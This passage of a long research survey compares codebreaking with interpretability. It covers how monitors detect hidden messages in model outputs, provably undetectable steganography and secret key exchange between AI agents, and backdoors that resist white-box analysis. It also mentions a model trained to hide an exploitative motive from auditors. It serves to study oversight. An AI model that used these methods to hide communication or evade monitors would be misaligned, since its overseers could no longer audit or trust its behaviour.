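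Nearly all of the unprescribed patterns, 675 of the 706, came from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The program could verify messages in 42.8% of that model's texts with the original list of procedures, the lowest share of the three models, and in 71.0% with the longer list, the highest. The texts were the same both times, so a ranking of models by their ability to hide messages may mostly reflect which patterns the analyst thought to check. The program could not find another 946 messages, either in a known pattern or in plain view, even though a model had decoded them correctly. Tailor and colleagues therefore caution that a failed check does not prove that a text contains no message.

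The choice of decoder matters just as much. On the same 158 texts with one type of pattern, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. To see where the weaker decoders failed, the researchers gave them increasing help with 72 texts:

| Decoder | Original instructions | Told how to extract the symbols | Given the correct symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 72 | 57 of 72 | 56 of 72 |
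| GPT-5.4 mini | 16 of 72 | 30 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

The last column counts only exact matches, while the others ignore differences in capitals and punctuation. GPT-5.4 mini always succeeded once it had the symbols, so most of the difficulty was evidently in finding them. This suggests that a monitor could extract candidate symbols with ordinary programs and use a language model only for the last step.

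A model can decode a hidden message and still report it inaccurately. Tailor and colleagues altered texts so that a single character of the hidden message changed, for example from "media molds us" to "meeia molds us". Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in four. When they replaced the entire message, the model returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading the text but correcting what it read towards likely English, much as Llama-8B turned "Cond" into the name of a former Secretary of State. An analyst can catch such corrections by re-encoding the decoded message and comparing the result with the text character by character.

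## How the codebreaker's tools compare with mechanistic interpretability

Westphal and colleagues tested for leaked passwords by combining a chosen-plaintext attack with probes, a standard interpretability tool. Cryptanalysis and interpretability are easy to combine in this way because several of their methods are similar. The table compares four pairs of methods, with the cipher method first in each cell and the network method second.

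| Pair | Access and data | What it returns | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-plaintext analysis; trained probes | Messages with their ciphertexts; labeled inputs with their activations | Key bits; a decoder for one property | A key opens every message. A probe reads only what its labels name, and the network may not use it. |
| Differential analysis; activation patching | Ciphertexts of chosen message pairs; paired inputs and the power to overwrite activations | How often one difference leads to another; how one component affects the output | Patching reaches into the middle of the computation, where a codebreaker usually can't go. |
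| Linear cryptanalysis; Fourier analysis | Many known pairs; outputs or activations for many inputs, ideally all | Biased XOR sums, and key bits from them; the frequencies a network uses | Designers keep a cipher's correlations tiny. A network may have a few large ones. |
| Ciphertext-only analysis; sparse autoencoders | Ciphertexts and knowledge of the language; a large set of unlabeled activations | Readable messages; a list of directions without names | Sensible text confirms a decryption. Nothing comparable confirms the list. |

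### Probes and patches

In *The Hittite problem*, Arora compares an interpretability researcher to a Hittite spy who can intercept and alter a foreign government's internal messages but can't decrypt them. With a probe, the spy can learn what someone could infer from the messages, but not what the government does with them.

The spy may not learn even that much from it. Suppose a network gives each word its own activation and doesn't represent nouns as a category. A probe with enough layers can still memorize from its labels which words are nouns, and so score perfectly. Testing the probe on words left out of its training data would expose the memorization, just as a fifth pair could refute the equations for the three-bit code.

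Activation patching tests what the network uses. Like differential analysis, it starts from two inputs that differ in a known way, but the analyst also intervenes inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a closely related experiment. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model seemed to represent Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and inserted the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

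The choice of replacement activation matters. Arora notes that setting activations to zero may only disrupt the network, because it might encode "no information" as some other vector. An average activation is usually a milder replacement, though the network may never have produced that exact value. Activations from randomly chosen inputs are at least values the network does produce.

Patching also gives narrower results than a difference table. Each entry in the table for PRESENT's S-box is a count over all 16 inputs and holds for every key. One patching experiment covers one pair of prompts, so an analyst has to repeat it on many pairs before making a general claim about a component.

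### Sorting activations without labels

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training penalizes a *sparse autoencoder* when many units of the code are active at once, so it learns to represent each input activation with only a few units.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because they suspect that models store more features than they have neurons, by letting the features overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three topics as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then responds to more than one topic. But if most texts are about a single topic, the activations lie along three rays, and a sparse autoencoder can find all three without labels. If the topics always occurred together in equal amounts,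 the three directions would cancel out and the autoencoder could not find them.

Using a sparse autoencoder is similar to solving a cryptogram from letter frequencies because both rely on an assumption about the hidden material. The cryptogram's solver assumes the text is in English, and a sparse autoencoder is designed on the assumption that few features are active at a time. But while the solver ends up with words, the autoencoder produces directions that a person or a language model has to name by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. Šekrst and Geld point out that these directions need not be readable, since training rewards only reconstruction. Researchers usually test a name by checking whether it predicts when the direction will be active, but a name for something merely correlated with the feature can also pass this test.

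### XOR sums are waves

Linear cryptanalysis and Fourier analysis are the same calculation on different kinds of input. The lowest output bit of PRESENT's S-box is y₀ = x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₁x₂. Write every bit as a sign, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. Any XOR sum of input bits then gives a pattern of 16 signs, one for each input. Multiplying this pattern by the signs of y₀ and averaging the products gives the correlation from the background section. It is also, by definition, a Fourier coefficient. For y₀, 12 of the 16 possible XOR sums have a coefficient of zero, and these four do not:

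| XOR sum | Correlation with y₀ |
|---|---|
| x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₀ ⊕ x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₀ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₀ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₃ | −1/2 |

Together, the four sums determine y₀ completely. For the input 6 (x₁ = x₂ = 1, the others 0), the sums are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their signs are −, +, + and −. Multiplying each sign by its correlation and adding the results gives −1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which means y₀ = 0. This matches the S-box, which maps 6 to A, whose lowest bit is 0.

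For every function with a one-bit output, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 (here, 4 × 1/4), so a designer can spread correlations out but can't remove them. If the correlations for one output bit of a 64-bit block were spread evenly over all 2⁶⁴ XOR sums, each would have a size of 2⁻³². By Heys's rule, an attack would then need about 2⁶⁶ known pairs, more than the 2⁶⁴ that exist.

For numbers modulo p, the patterns are ordinary waves, cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p), where the frequency k is the number of full waves that fit into p steps. In both cases the patterns suit the operation. XORing a key into the input can flip a correlation's sign but can't change its size, and adding a secret number s modulo p shifts each wave by 2πks/p without changing its size. On a 12-hour clock, a secret of 3 shifts the wave of frequency 1 by a quarter turn, so an analyst can work out the secret by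 measuring the shift.

### Five frequencies in a network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used such waves to explain the clock-addition network from the background section, a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those pairs early and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

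The network stores a list of 128 numbers for each input from 0 to 112. When the researchers took the Fourier transform of these lists, only six of the 56 possible frequencies stood out, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these values of k, the network proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
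3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The network then adds the scores for the five frequencies. The waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14 alone, 37 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps at this frequency make almost one full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

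The researchers tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the correct answer a probability close to one.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
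| Keep only the ten directions for their sines and cosines in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. This is strong causal evidence that the network depends on these frequencies and little else. Codebreakers can measure a correlation in a cipher, but they usually can't remove it to test its effect.

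The tests say less about how the neurons carry out the multiplication in step 2, and later researchers concentrated on that.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods. A standard transformer added angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method the paper calls the Clock. A version with fixed attention, which can't easily multiply its inputs, also placed the numbers on circles but took the midpoint between the two inputs' positions.

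On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both equal 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Each sum therefore corresponds to a line through the center, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, or equivalently the right pair of opposite pizza slices. This Pizza method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

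The circles look the same in both networks, so a Fourier transform of the stored numbers doesn't distinguish them. The output scores differ, because under the Pizza method they depend on how far apart the two inputs are. When the researchers kept a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, which might have seemed a good fit if no other formula had been tested.

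The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Using several circles corrects errors because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard network got every sum right with three circles.

Neither account explained how the middle layer works. Researchers had confirmed what it computes by running it on every input, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024) do not regard this as an explanation. They found that each neuron in a Pizza network acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral that turns half the angle of a + b into the whole angle. From this they derived a limit on the layer's error that holds for all inputs, without running the layer on each one.

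McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer fits well in every group. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with many moduli matched this prediction.

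The finding that networks use these frequencies has held up, but the account of how networks combine them has changed three times. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, confirmed by altering the network's weights. Results on other tasks are less settled. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical groups, but according to McCracken and colleagues, a later study of networks trained on permutations found a different mechanism. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some modular operations have no known formula to look for.

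### Turning activations into English and back

*Natural language autoencoders* use ordinary text where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build both halves of the autoencoder from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in the place where a word would enter the model, and writes four or five short descriptions. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off after the layer that produced the activation, outputs an estimate of the activation from those descriptions.

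The measure of success is the share of variation explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. It is 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries written by Claude, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic announced the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The best evidence for it comes from editing the descriptions. At the end of a line of verse, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

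That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A better experiment used a prompt that asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit contained no instruction to give an odd number. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

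Natural language autoencoders have also revealed things that other tools missed. In an auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit known biases in its grading system and to hide this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. Natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer also produced descriptions of the habits but not the motive.

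Another test uses models trained to play the word game Taboo, which hint at a secret word but never say it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 such models, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer couldn't have copied the word from the model's replies, but it might sometimes have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and verbalized the difference, which recovered the secret word for most of the models. This is a differential analysis that changes the weights instead of the input.

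### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The descriptions contain many errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders released by Anthropic and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. When one of the researchers' own autoencoders was given a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, its output gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The percentages may overstate the errors in claims about a model's plans, because the source text can't support those claims even if they are true.

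Yet the descriptions are informative enough that another language model, working from one alone, could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. As Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, reconstruction and usefulness improved together, while false claims and bad writing increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so training may not always increase it, but neither team found that better reconstruction made false claims rarer.

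Šekrst and Geld explain that a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it without saying what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first tells a reader how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Reconstruction gives no reason to prefer the first. A false description can also score well if its words lead the reconstructor to the right region of activation space.

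Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found support for this view by deleting claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. Being on topic therefore helps reconstruction somewhat, whether or not the claim is true. They tested only claims about the input text, so the result isn't direct evidence about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

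Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. "East or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so a reconstructor that must give a single guess does no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which makes such partial information useful. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of false claims.

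A description can score high overall while mixing true and false statements, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates the faithfulness of each claim separately. For a similar reason, a successful round trip was weak evidence in the translation of agent languages.

### Checking a key and checking an explanation

A codebreaker who finds a key can check it quickly by decrypting another message. With a good cipher, a wrong key produces noise even if it is nearly correct. The person checking doesn't need to know how the codebreaker found the key.

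An explanation of a network can be mostly right, like the Clock formula that explained 75% of a Pizza network's scores, so checking it takes more work. The analyst has to derive a prediction that rival explanations don't share, then change the network to test it. The Dallas experiment did this well, because an analyst who was wrong about Texas would have had no reason to expect "Sacramento". However, the researchers found the Texas feature in a substitute network trained to imitate the model. Šekrst and Geld accept the test with that reservation, because the answer came from the original model and a misleading substitute would probably have predicted effects that did not occur.

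Some claims are hard to test even with interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model never mentioned such a suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial-sounding prompts would behave the same way. The experiments therefore show that the model distinguishes tests from real use, but not that it believes it is being tested.

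Anthropic's researchers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means, which is easiest for ordinary behavior. Hidden goals are harder to confirm. The auditing exercise could be scored only because the researchers had planted the goal, and nobody has a known answer to check against for a production model.

The error limit that Yip and colleagues derived comes closest to the check a codebreaker has, because anyone with the weights can recompute it, but it covers only one layer of a very small network.

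### Is interpretability codebreaking?

The comparison is useful partly because cryptanalysts always state what the attacker has access to, and doing the same for networks would make results easier to judge. In the auditing exercise, for instance, the autoencoder's training data did not include the documents that described the grading biases, but both of its halves started as copies of a model that had been trained on them. The autoencoder's recovery of this knowledge is impressive, but an analyst without the weights could not have done this.

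Knowledge also transfers between the fields, since Benamira and colleagues could interpret a neural distinguisher largely because they understood the cipher it attacked.

The main argument against the comparison is that most networks were not trained to resist analysis. Training can even make a network easier to read. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which led their network to discard what it had memorized and concentrate on a few frequencies. A single transform of the network's stored numbers then revealed which frequencies mattered. Without that penalty or a similar one, the network did not learn to add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training.

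Networks can still be hard to read. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to interpret a one-layer network trained on one task, and overlapping features can obscure a network's structure even if nobody wanted to hide it. But the difficulty has different causes than in a cipher, and methods for finding faint biases may be the wrong place to start.

Codebreakers also assume that there is a message to recover. This is reasonable when a model writes its reasoning in ROT-13, but it may be wrong for an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that models may hold information they can't put into words, such as the trigger of a secretly implanted behavior, which other methods can sometimes detect. An analyst who expects a plaintext may accept a paragraph as the decoded message just because it is fluent.

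Reverse engineering is probably a better general model than codebreaking. Sharkey and colleagues describe it in three steps, which are breaking a system into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. They apply the same steps to engines and software. The codebreaker's suspicion is appropriate when training has rewarded concealment, as it did for the models that Westphal and colleagues trained against their own detector.

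## Hidden messages that no analysis can read

When an analyst finds no hidden message, there may be none, or it may be hidden too well to find. Mathematicians can prove that some messages are impossible to read and that others are impossible even to detect. These proofs hold against any amount of computing power, but only under certain conditions, which a network that learned its code in training may not meet.

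### Perfect secrecy for two bits

Claude Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change how likely any message is. In symbols, p(m | c) = p(m) for every message m and ciphertext c.

The two-bit one-time pad has this property. A message m becomes the ciphertext c only if the key is m ⊕ c. That is one key out of four equally likely ones, so p(c | m) = 1/4 for every m and c. Averaging over the messages gives p(c) = 1/4 as well, however common each message is. Bayes' rule then gives

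p(m | c) = p(c | m) · p(m) / p(c) = (1/4) · p(m) / (1/4) = p(m).

For example, suppose an eavesdropper knows how often the sender uses each message and intercepts the ciphertext 10:

| Message | Probability before | Key needed to produce 10 | Probability of this message with this key | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 11 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 00 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
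| 11 | 1/8 | 01 | 1/32 | 1/8 |

A faster computer would not help, because the table already contains everything the eavesdropper could calculate.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so hiding 1,000 bits takes 1,000 bits of fresh key. If the only possible keys were 00 and 11, for example, the ciphertext 10 could come only from the messages 10 and 01, and the eavesdropper could rule out the other two. Ciphers with short keys, such as AES, are secure only because eavesdroppers have limited computing power.

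### Hiding that a message exists

A one-time pad hides what a message says but not that someone sent it. A string of random bits at the end of a polite email would attract attention. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how noticeable hidden messages are. It compares the distribution of ordinary text, C, with the distribution of text that carries messages, S:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log(C(x)/S(x)),

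where the sum runs over all possible texts x. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs, also called relative entropy. If it is zero, no test can do better than guessing.

Suppose a model normally ends 75% of its emails with "Thanks" and 25% with "Cheers". If it uses this choice to send one random bit per email, each word appears half the time. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy is 0.75 · log(1.5) + 0.25 · log(0.5), or about 0.13.

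*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) shows how this measure limits a detector's accuracy. If half of all texts carry hidden messages, no detector can be right more often than 1/2 + ½√(D/2). For the emails, this limit is 62.8%. The best strategy is to flag every email with "Cheers", which is right 62.5% of the time.

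The relative entropies of independent texts add, so small leaks accumulate. If each email has a relative entropy of 0.0001, a detector given one email can be right at most 50.4% of the time. After 10,000 emails, the total is 1 and the limit rises to 85%. The limit stays at 50% for any number of emails only if the relative entropy is exactly zero.

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes perfect undetectability from two weaker standards that depend on the observer. A message is perceptually undetectable if a particular observer sees nothing unusual. For example, most readers would miss a message spelled out in the first letters of successive lines, but a reader told to look for one would find it. A message is computationally undetectable if no detector with realistic computing power can find it.

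### Text with exactly the right statistics

The statistical difference between text with a hidden message and text without one can be zero. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota et al., 2022) starts from the fact that a well-encrypted message looks like random bits. A language model also uses randomness to choose among possible next words. If encrypted bits guide these choices while keeping each word's probability the same, every text appears exactly as often as it would without a message.

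A *coupling* is a joint distribution that links two given distributions without changing either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method of hiding messages in text is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a coupling between the encrypted bits and ordinary text. The coupling with the lowest entropy carries the most information. When they tested their method on GPT-2, the relative entropy between ordinary text and text with hidden messages was about the size of the computer's rounding errors, while three earlier methods gave values many orders of magnitude larger.

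The proof holds only if the sender and receiver share a secret key and know the exact distribution of ordinary text. The sender also needs a private source of randomness, and the software that picks the words must follow the calculated probabilities exactly.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) achieved perfect security without full knowledge of a source's distribution, but only for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It also showed that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. The exact distribution is much easier to know for text from a language model, because anyone who can run the model on the same prompt can calculate it.

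The condition about word choice is harder for a model to meet by itself. A language model outputs probabilities, and separate software picks the words, so the model doesn't control the randomness. An agent that can run its own programs has more control over word choice. The 2022 method also has practical problems. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that it sometimes decodes bits incorrectly and is too slow for a language model's full vocabulary.

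Agents may not need to share a key in advance. In *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) study how two agents working for different organizations can hold a secret conversation within one that looks honest. Their method requires only that enough of the visible messages are somewhat unpredictable. They conclude that auditing transcripts cannot by itself rule out secret coordination. Unlike the secrecy Shannon proved, the secrecy of this kind of key exchange depends on the auditor having limited computing power.

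### Watching what a message does

Cachin's measure is hard to apply to a model's written reasoning, because an auditor has no sample of reasoning without hidden messages to compare it with. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting such a sample would be circular, since the auditor would first have to know which reasoning contains hidden messages.

They propose looking at behavior instead. The auditor gives the same text to a receiver that may have the code and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. If the text helps the receiver much more, it probably contains something that only the receiver can read. This test can detect even a message with a relative entropy of zero.

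In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips with code words, such as "Sun" or "East" for heads. The model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points, but a model that had not learned the code got only about 8% of that benefit from the same reasoning. In another experiment, they planted six codes in summaries of loan applications. The test detected all six. Paraphrasing the summaries hardly affected two codes that relied on the meaning of the text.

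Anwar and colleagues also proved that the test can miss some hidden messages. Suppose the useful answer is a bit Y, and the hidden message is Y ⊕ W, where W is a random bit that the receiver will see only after deployment, perhaps in a file. During the audit, the message is useless even to a receiver that can decode it. Once the receiver has W, it can calculate Y. W acts as a one-time-pad key that the auditor left out of the test.

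For any finite list of audit tasks, there is a hidden message that affects none of them but matters for some other task. However, such a message can't help the receiver with any task on the list, and each task the auditor adds can only reduce the number of messages that escape.

### What the weights add

Shannon's proof assumes that the analyst lacks the key. If a network decrypts a message itself, it must get the key from its weights or its input, and an analyst with white-box access has both. Reading the message may still be very difficult, but Shannon's proof does not rule it out.

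The message must also affect the activations. If one hidden message makes a network answer "yes" and another makes it answer "no", the activations from which it computes the answer must differ. Westphal and colleagues' probes for leaked passwords relied on this. However, the difference can be hard to find.

Suppose a layer has 8,192 activations that are each 0 or 1, and the hidden bit is the XOR of 20 of them. If the activations are otherwise random, any 19 of the 20 give no information about the hidden bit, so a linear probe will fail. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 20 activations, too many to try. Yet a codebreaker could find the right 20 from about 8,200 sets of activations whose hidden bit is known, using the same algebra as for the three-bit code in the background section. If some of those known bits are wrong at random, that algebra no longer works. No efficient method is known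 for the general problem with errors, and cryptographers have built ciphers that rely on its difficulty.

The network still has to combine the 20 activations before it can act on the bit, so a readable copy may appear in a later layer. Cryptographers have studied whether a program can use a secret without revealing it to someone who has the complete code.

### Programs that hide how they work

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Ideally, having the rewritten code would be no more useful than running the program on chosen inputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

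The main idea uses two programs. The first outputs a secret value b when its input is a secret 128-bit password a, and otherwise outputs zero. The second takes a program as input, runs it on a, and reports whether the result is b. Someone who has the code of both can give the first program to the second and get a "yes". Someone who can only run them on chosen inputs can't tell the first program from one that always outputs zero without guessing the password, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Rewriting the first program's code doesn't hide the difference, because any version that behaves the same still passes the second program's check.

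Barak and colleagues combined such programs into one whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any version of it. Under standard assumptions, the result also applies to simple circuits that resemble neural networks with a fixed number of layers and with neurons that output 0 or 1. But they call their example "somewhat contrived", and although it shows that some programs' secrets can't be hidden, it doesn't show that an analyst can understand every program.

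They also defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which their proof doesn't rule out. If two programs are the same size and always produce the same outputs, their obfuscated versions must be impossible to tell apart with realistic computing power. This could prevent an analyst from learning how a network works. If one network decodes a hidden message and another reaches the same outputs without doing so, the analyst couldn't tell from the obfuscated code which was which.

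Cryptographers now believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies it to neural networks. With this technique, a developer can insert a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior activated by a secret input, and users can't detect it even if they have all the weights. The result assumes that developers routinely obfuscate their models before releasing them. Ordinary training doesn't include this step, and current obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

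### Backdoors and the limits of white-box analysis

A backdoor's trigger is a kind of hidden message to the network. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes whether a defender can recognize one. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function and then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes for the trigger and for almost no other input. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

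The defender can use examples of the function's behavior to predict what the original would output for a given input. If the actual output differs, the input is probably the trigger. This works efficiently for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense exists for general programs of reasonable size, provided that indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist.

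Trained networks fall somewhere between these cases. Training found them, which suggests they may be easier than arbitrary programs. But the positive result requires an algorithm that can learn every function in the class, which is a much stronger condition than finding one network that does well on one task.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) give a stronger result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* for a restricted type of network. Its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers, and its later layers can't stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The trainer chooses the random matrix together with a secret pattern that hardly affects the output when added to any input. Honestly made networks also have such patterns, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently.

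The weights therefore contain almost no evidence of tampering, since the dishonest trainer differs from an honest one in knowing the pattern. The remaining statistical difference between the two kinds of network is on the order of √(m/n). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, reducing it to 1% requires compressing the input 10,000 to 1, which would turn a color image of 256 by 256 pixels into about 20 numbers. The theorem may therefore have little relevance to networks that people would want to use. It also concerns a pattern that a person planted, not one that training produced.

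### Does training find strong ciphers?

Probably the best reason for optimism is that gradient training rarely finds strong ciphers. It improves a network in small steps, so it works best when a partial solution already earns some reward. A partly learned cipher usually earns little. If a message bit is the XOR of a ciphertext bit and a random key bit, a receiver that uses only one of them does no better than chance. The same is true of a receiver that uses only 19 of the bits in an XOR of 20 random bits. Bogdanov and colleagues add that ciphers depend on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which networks that learn from noisy data don't easily express, and that small changes to a cipher can destroy its security.

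Several experiments support this view. The networks trained by Abadi and Andersen and by Modesitt and colleagues often failed to learn a usable cipher. The language models Guo tested reasoned poorly in uncommon ciphers. Anwar and colleagues' coin-flip model learned a simple list of code words, and monitors worked out the simpler version of this list more often when they had more time to reason.

There is also evidence that networks can learn to send hidden messages. Coutinho and colleagues' networks learned one-time pads in nearly every run once the eavesdropper was strong enough and the architecture suited XOR. In *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, Liu used reinforcement learning to train a model with 27 billion weights to pass itself a hidden one-bit message. It reached 100% accuracy within 20 training steps in all ten runs, compared with 55% for controls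 in which the sender couldn't see the bit. This task is much easier than inventing a cipher, because the message was a single bit and training rewarded success directly, but the result shows that a large model can quickly learn to send a hidden message when training rewards it.

The lack of examples from ordinary training is weaker evidence than it seems. If strong codes appeared in 3% of training runs, researchers who examined 100 runs would still have a 5% chance of finding none, even if they could recognize every such code. If a hidden message has a relative entropy of zero, a failed search of transcripts is no evidence either way, because the search would fail whether or not the message existed. Experiments with planted codes are more informative because researchers know what is there, but the experiments can test only the kinds of code that someone has thought to plant.

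Capable models may not need to be trained to invent a cipher. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own Enigma simulator, and a model that can do that can presumably also write a program for a modern cipher. It would then not matter that XOR is hard to learn by gradient descent. The model would still need to hide the key from the analyst, which is hard if the analyst has a record of its activations and every program it ran.
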